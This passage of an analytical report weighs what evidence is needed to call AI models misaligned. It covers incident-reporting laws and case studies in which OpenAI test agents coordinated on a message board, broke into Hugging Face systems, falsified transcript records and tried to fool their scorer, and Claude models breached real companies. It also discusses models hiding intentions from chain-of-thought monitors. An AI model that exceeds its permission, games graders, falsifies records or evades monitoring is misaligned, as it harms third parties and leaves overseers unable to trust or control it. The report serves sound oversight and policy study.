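|---|---|---|---|
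| Investigate | 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Report to a regulator | 5% | 0.5% | 21% |
| Restrict the model's tools | 10% | 1% | 36% |
| Pause training | 30% | 4% | 68% |
| Withdraw the model | 50% | 9% | 83% |
| Declare it misaligned in public | 75% | 23% | 94% |

If everyone puts the probability of misalignment at 20 per cent, they all would investigate and none would make a public declaration, but they disagree about the four steps in between. With the original costs, the company should report the incident and restrict the model's tools. The person who expects catastrophe would also pause training and withdraw the model, while the sceptic would only investigate. Better evidence might settle the argument, because at 2 per cent or less the person who expects catastrophe would no longer pause training or withdraw the model, and at 85 per cent even the sceptic would withdraw it.

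The investigation is therefore worth doing on almost any view. While it runs, the company can restrict the model's tools for a few days, which would cost much less than the permanent restriction in the table.

People also disagree about whose losses the table should include. A developer loses revenue when it withdraws a model, while much of the harm from a misaligned one may fall on strangers. A developer that counts only its own losses will choose thresholds that are too high for everyone else. This is a good reason for legislators to set at least the threshold for reporting, since reporting costs little and lets someone outside the company judge whether the evidence meets the other thresholds.

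### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth, which does not, is a model using deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

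The deletion of monitoring code might fall into this fourth category, but only if the model used deception, so the developer has to judge what the model knew. The word "discovering" is also a weakness, because a developer could think there is a 20 per cent chance that its model deceived it and still say it has not yet discovered an incident. OpenAI says that it triages and investigates potential incidents, then analyses whether they meet the legal criteria for reporting. This is reasonable, but it makes the developer the first judge of whether the duty applies.

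New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a lower and clearer trigger. A developer had 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The "reasonable belief" wording resembles the U.S. Supreme Court's description of probable cause. Incidents included a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Meeting that test required evidence of what the model did, but not of what it knew. New York has since amended the Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

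Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents. They must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The deadline is shorter for deaths and some other grave events. The duty applies whether or not the system meant to cause harm. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

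Reasonable belief and reasonable likelihood are much weaker requirements than proof, but both are probably stricter than the 5 per cent threshold in the table. Legislators may have good reasons for choosing a stricter standard. If developers reported every suspicion that reached 5 per cent, a small regulator could receive more reports than it could read, and each false positive would do more harm. A brief confidential notice would reduce that harm for the developer, but not for the regulator's staff.

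### Judging conduct alone

The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should stop looking for intentions in AI systems. Liability often depends on intent, and they think current systems lack intentions in the human sense. If courts still required intent, a company could escape liability by using software to do things its employees may not legally do. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold AI systems to objective standards of conduct, and hold the people who build and use them responsible for the risks.

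This works well for compensation. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer loses the same amount whether the agent was confused or hostile, and a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care. The court would also avoid an argument about whether one part of a network "knew" what another part was doing.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes close to judging a model by its conduct. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if conducted by a human". But crimes such as theft depend partly on the person's state of mind. If the definition includes the mental element of each crime, OpenAI has to decide what the model intended. If it covers only the outward act, it will include many honest mistakes.

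Some of the company's decisions do not require a finding of intent either. Suppose restricting the tools of the model that deleted its monitoring code would prevent $8 million of harm even if the model was only confused. The restriction costs $5 million, so it is worthwhile whether or not the model is misaligned. The 10 per cent threshold in the table applies only if a confused model would be unlikely to do much more damage.

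However, conduct is a poor guide when the right remedy depends on the motive, as it does for the deleted monitoring code. Suppose a filter on destructive commands costs $100,000 but works only if the model was confused. A model trying to escape monitoring would bypass the filter and cause $30 million of harm. Stronger containment would work in either case, but costs $4 million. The company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model wanted to escape.

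- With the filter, the expected cost is $100,000 plus 20 per cent of $30 million, or $6.1 million.
- With containment, the cost is $4 million.
- If an investigation costing $500,000 could establish the motive, the company would pay for the filter 80 per cent of the time and for containment 20 per cent of the time. Including the investigation, the expected cost is $1.38 million.

A company that judged only the deletion, without investigating the model's intent, would buy containment and spend an average of $2.62 million more than necessary. The saving from investigating would shrink if the investigation were often wrong, because a model wrongly cleared of wanting to escape would get only the filter.

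Ignoring motives can also make the results of training misleading. If a company penalises a model for deleting monitoring code and the deletions stop, the model may have learned to leave the code alone, or to interfere with it in ways the company doesn't notice. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which models seem to have learned to hide their intentions when researchers monitored their chains of thought to prevent cheating. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines would keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning during training, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. That reasoning is useful to investigators mainly as evidence of why the model acted, so a company that judged only conduct would have little reason to preserve it.

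## Judging the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by each standard

OpenAI preserved the written reasoning of most of the AI agents connected with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and let three outside investigators read it. Air crash investigators have no such record, because a cockpit recorder captures what pilots say, not what they think. The agents' written reasoning makes it possible to judge each part of the allegation separately: what the agents did, what they knew, what they wanted and whether they would do it again. The verdicts below are this report's own; neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators applied a legal standard of proof.

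### What happened

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and its instructions allowed it to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

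According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with more safeguards.

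Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### Who investigated

The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they interviewed nine researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of computing.

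The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, six of which closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, could remove any non-public information from their report, and limited them to thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced how they drafted the report. One critic called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB.

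The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, which is like having one of the accused sort the documents for a trial. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

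OpenAI's report and theirs also draw on many of the same records, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent inquiries would be.

### What the agents did

The break-in is proved beyond reasonable doubt. Hugging Face detected it without knowing whose agents were involved, and found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced while responding to the attack. The two companies had different interests and separate records, and OpenAI was admitting something that damaged it.

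The number of agents is less certain. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol did the counting. The investigators had good coverage of the messages, and their software traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen ones to the exact action that had written them. But most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity.

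At least 96 transcripts also contained false records the agents had created. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but the investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All the alterations they found were small and obvious tests, so they cast no real doubt on the break-in. They would matter much more in a case against a single agent, where the transcript might be the only evidence.

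### What the agents understood about permission

The agents often wrote that they were doing something OpenAI had not intended. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes another, which called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task.

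Some agents also distinguished acceptable from unacceptable conduct while they acted, which is much better evidence of knowledge than an ability to do so when asked later. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another could have deleted or rebooted Hugging Face's machines and held back on ethical grounds, but kept using credentials it had no right to. When an agent asked its peers whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, one vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access.

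Some agents also gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions. Between three and six considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none did.

Fortune (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on 29 July, under a heading stating that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It cited Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack and said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But his remark is about the agent's purpose, and an intruder who doesn't mean to cause damage can still know that he is intruding.

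A better objection is that the agents may have taken one another's messages as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and many agents received assignments through the message board. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A second agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. But the first agent had already noted that the user's request did not cover Hugging Face, and the second agent's encouragement could not change that.

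Some of the agents' wording is also too hesitant to prove knowledge. The *Model Penal Code* counts awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of it, but an agent that writes "arguably unauthorized" may have thought the probability was lower. The agent would still have noticed a serious risk and carried on, which is closer to recklessness.

The largest gap is in how many agents the investigators checked. To save time, they looked for this kind of knowledge in only 10 to 30 transcripts, from about 285 that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. If they had read 30 transcripts chosen at random from the 700 attackers, and every one had shown that the agent knew, they could have been 95 per cent confident only that at least 90 per cent of the attackers knew. With 10 transcripts, that 90 per cent would fall to 74 per cent. They report only that agents "often"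 expressed this knowledge, which is weaker still, yet they state in their summary, without qualification, that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical.

The claim that some agents knew they were exceeding their permission could meet the reasonable doubt standard, because those agents wrote that they were exceeding it and then continued. The claim that most of the 700 knew meets the preponderance standard but not reasonable doubt. If nobody has examined a particular agent's transcript, the case against it rests on what the other agents knew, like the case against the spectator at the rodeo.

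### What the agents were after

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents wanted to pass the test. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Around 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. But the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

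The agents' situation is more persuasive than the percentages. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the correct flag, obtained by cheating. They believed that a scorer would check how they had got it and fail them. An agent that has the answer and expects to fail anyway has little reason to steal the answer again, but a strong reason to learn how the scorer works. So the investigators' view is more likely than not correct. OpenAI's version of the test in fact made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

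Which of the two motives the agents had affects what OpenAI should fix. If they wanted solutions, OpenAI could do a lot by keeping solutions out of reach. If they wanted to hide their cheating, OpenAI also has to deal with models that think about how to deceive their graders.

#### Evidence of a hostile purpose

Some evidence suggests that the agents wanted more than a passing score. Of the 100 agents classified, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. A group of agents with a hostile long-term plan would probably gather access in much the same way.

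But the attack was closely tied to tasks that agents could not complete. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. If the agents had been hostile from the start, those with easy tasks should have been interested in the attack too.

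This comparison overstates the case against hostility, because an agent that solves its task stops working and has less time to find the message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they worked. Still, an agent that submits its answer and stops, when it could have stayed to gather more power, is not behaving as if it had a hostile plan.

The investigators also found very little reasoning about deceiving humans rather than automated checks. The clearest examples were the misleading descriptions agents gave to Hugging Face. The lack of such reasoning is only modest evidence against hostility, because GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the searching, and the first search for deception had missed the falsified records. Suppose the search would report nothing serious in half of the cases where agents were plotting against humans and in 95 per cent of the cases where they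 were not. Finding nothing serious would then cut the odds of a plot by only about half.

Rerunning the model would be the best way to determine its intent. Investigators could truthfully tell the agents that nobody would check how they had obtained the flag. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the attacks should then nearly stop. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and neither the outside investigators nor its own researchers could use it.

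The claim that the agents were mainly trying to pass the test easily meets the preponderance standard, and probably the clear and convincing standard too. It isn't proven beyond a reasonable doubt, because nobody has tested it experimentally. The claim that they had a hostile long-term goal doesn't meet even the preponderance standard.

### Whether the agents would do it again

Wijk and colleagues could not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should cover all three, though it could take weeks or months. The evidence about the agents' disposition therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

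OpenAI calls the attack misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario" and attributes it to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very long working times and messages from other agents. The company has an obvious interest in describing the attack this way, but it also published evidence against that description. During a training run that contributed to the research model, the model increasingly probed parts of its environment that were out of bounds. Serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, also rose sharply.

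The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. In May, agents working on a spreadsheet and a protein database had looked for unauthorised ways to get missing files. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it. When the website did not allow this, the agent took control of the computer to change the time, and OpenAI's training process rewarded it for succeeding. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack also makes it harder to treat the problem as a quirk of one model.

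A rare combination of circumstances can bring out a common tendency. A driver who speeds whenever he is late might crash only once, on an icy night when the car ahead has a faulty brake light, so the crash would be an outlier even though speeding is normal for him.

OpenAI's best evidence that ordinary users face less danger is an experiment it ran after the incident. It found that the instructions and software used in its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary and covers only one kind of task. The remaining risk also depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI does not give. If that rate were 1 in 10, a hundredfold reduction would bring it to 1 in 1,000, and a company that ran a million difficult tasks would still see about a thousand break-ins.

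The research model more likely than not had a general tendency to go out of bounds when it was stuck. This finding is not proven beyond a reasonable doubt, because it depends on one company's automated review of its own records. The evidence does not establish that the models would do the same in ordinary products, even by a preponderance.

### Two meanings of "misaligned"

People who call the agents misaligned may mean that the agents knowingly exceeded their permission, which is close to Google DeepMind's definition, or that the agents were pursuing a hostile long-term goal. The evidence supports these two claims to very different degrees. A third meaning lies between them.

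| Meaning of "misaligned" | What it requires | Preponderance | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly exceeded permission | Act and knowledge | Met for most of the attackers | Could be met for some of them |
| Put a passing score above its instructions | Act, knowledge and that purpose | Met for most of the attackers | Not met without further experiments |
| Pursued a hostile long-term goal | Act, knowledge, a hostile purpose and a lasting disposition | Not met | Not met |

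A rough estimate might be a 95 per cent probability that at least some agents were misaligned in the first sense, and a 3 per cent probability that any were misaligned in the last sense. Under the invented figures from the earlier example of the deleted monitoring code, a 95 per cent probability would justify every step up to a public declaration, and 3 per cent would justify only an investigation.

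But the costs should change with the definition too. A model with a hostile long-term goal could do far more harm than one that cheats on tests. If leaving it in use would cost $30 billion instead of $300 million, and wrongly withdrawing it would still cost $300 million, the threshold for withdrawal would fall from 50 to about 1 per cent. A 3 per cent chance of hostility could then justify withdrawing the model, but it would not justify announcing that the model was hostile.

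OpenAI calls the agents' actions both "misaligned" and "unintended". "Unintended" describes OpenAI's own intent, and the agents could still have acted deliberately. Similarly, when Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said publicly that he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, he was talking about the company, not its agents.

The agents' knowledge would not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack or wanted it. A civil claim for negligence would probably depend on whether the staff took reasonable care, including in how they responded to earlier warnings.

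### The standards implied by OpenAI's response

OpenAI had several warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed some and failed to act on others. OpenAI discovered the attack after an alert on 19 July, and its decisions before and after that date imply very different standards of proof.

| Date | Decision | What OpenAI knew | Standard it implied |
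|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the evaluation continue | Agents were scanning the internal network and using an improvised message board | More than reasonable suspicion before stopping |
| 20 July | Stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Reasonable suspicion for stopping; preponderance for telling Hugging Face |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it | The agents had carried out the attack, but outsiders had not yet examined their motives | Preponderance at most, as to intent |
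| 26 August | Published reports calling the behaviour misaligned | The results of its own investigation and the outside one | Clear and convincing evidence |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. Stopping a test for a few days does little harm, so it should not require much evidence. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July.

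OpenAI says the people in charge of the response in July did not realise that the message board existed or how significant it was, although an internal team had seen signs of it in late May. On this account, the evidence was divided among people who each saw only part of it, so nobody weighed it all, and a lower standard of proof would not have solved that problem. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

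Stopping the research model on 25 July was reasonable even though OpenAI had not established why the agents acted as they did, because their conduct alone justified it. Only a few employees used the model and it was not going to be released, so stopping it by mistake would have done little harm. Locking the model away also meant the investigators could not test its motives. OpenAI could have avoided this by letting a few investigators run the model in a sealed environment, and may still be able to do so because the model still exists.

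OpenAI did not claim that each of the derived models had attacked anyone, so the decision to stop them required an inference about how they were disposed to behave. A court could not imprison a man because his brother had committed a burglary, but the inference is much stronger for AI models because a derived model inherits much of what its predecessor learned.

OpenAI also delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. These delays implied an even lower standard, because they covered models that had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did have some specific grounds for concern. On 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of the attack and partly because of Astra's abilities, so the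 delays do not show how much weight it gave to misalignment alone.

If OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for alerts had covered the June alert, staff would have had to pause the evaluation, because the alert was genuine and nobody could have proved it false.

OpenAI also says that its present monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company has improved its methods using what it learned from this attack, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a different one.

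### What Anthropic's models believed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests were meant to run in isolated, fictional environments, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access.

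Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July and suspended all cyber evaluations that day, after detecting possible internet access. Anthropic had identified the three incidents by the next day. It therefore acted on much weaker evidence than OpenAI's staff had in June, but it had a higher prior because it knew what had just happened at OpenAI.

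All three models wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation. The testers had asked Claude to attack the systems in front of it, and it would have had permission if those systems had been fictional. A model that sincerely believed they were fictional made a mistake, because it did not know that it was exceeding its permission. The attack on Hugging Face differs importantly in that some agents wrote that they were attacking a real third party outside their task.

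That defence may not cover the whole incident. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that each model responded differently to evidence that its target was real. If a model stopped at that point, there is a strong case that it had been mistaken. One that noticed the evidence and carried on would at least have been reckless. A model that explained the evidence away is harder to judge. If it still sincerely believed that the target was fictional, it lacked knowledge but may have been negligent. Anthropic later judged the behaviour to be misalignment, including recklessness.

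Claude also had some reason to assume that its targets were fictional. According to the law firm Lowenstein, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six affected ones, or about one in 23,500. If targets were real about that often, and a model saw a clue that was 1,000 times as likely with a real target as with a fictional one, the probability that the target was real would still be only about 4 per cent. The model would be right to think that the target was probably fictional. But if breaking into a real company is even 100 times as bad as abandoning a test, the model should have stopped, because 4 per cent is above the roughly 1 per cent at which stopping becomes the better choice.
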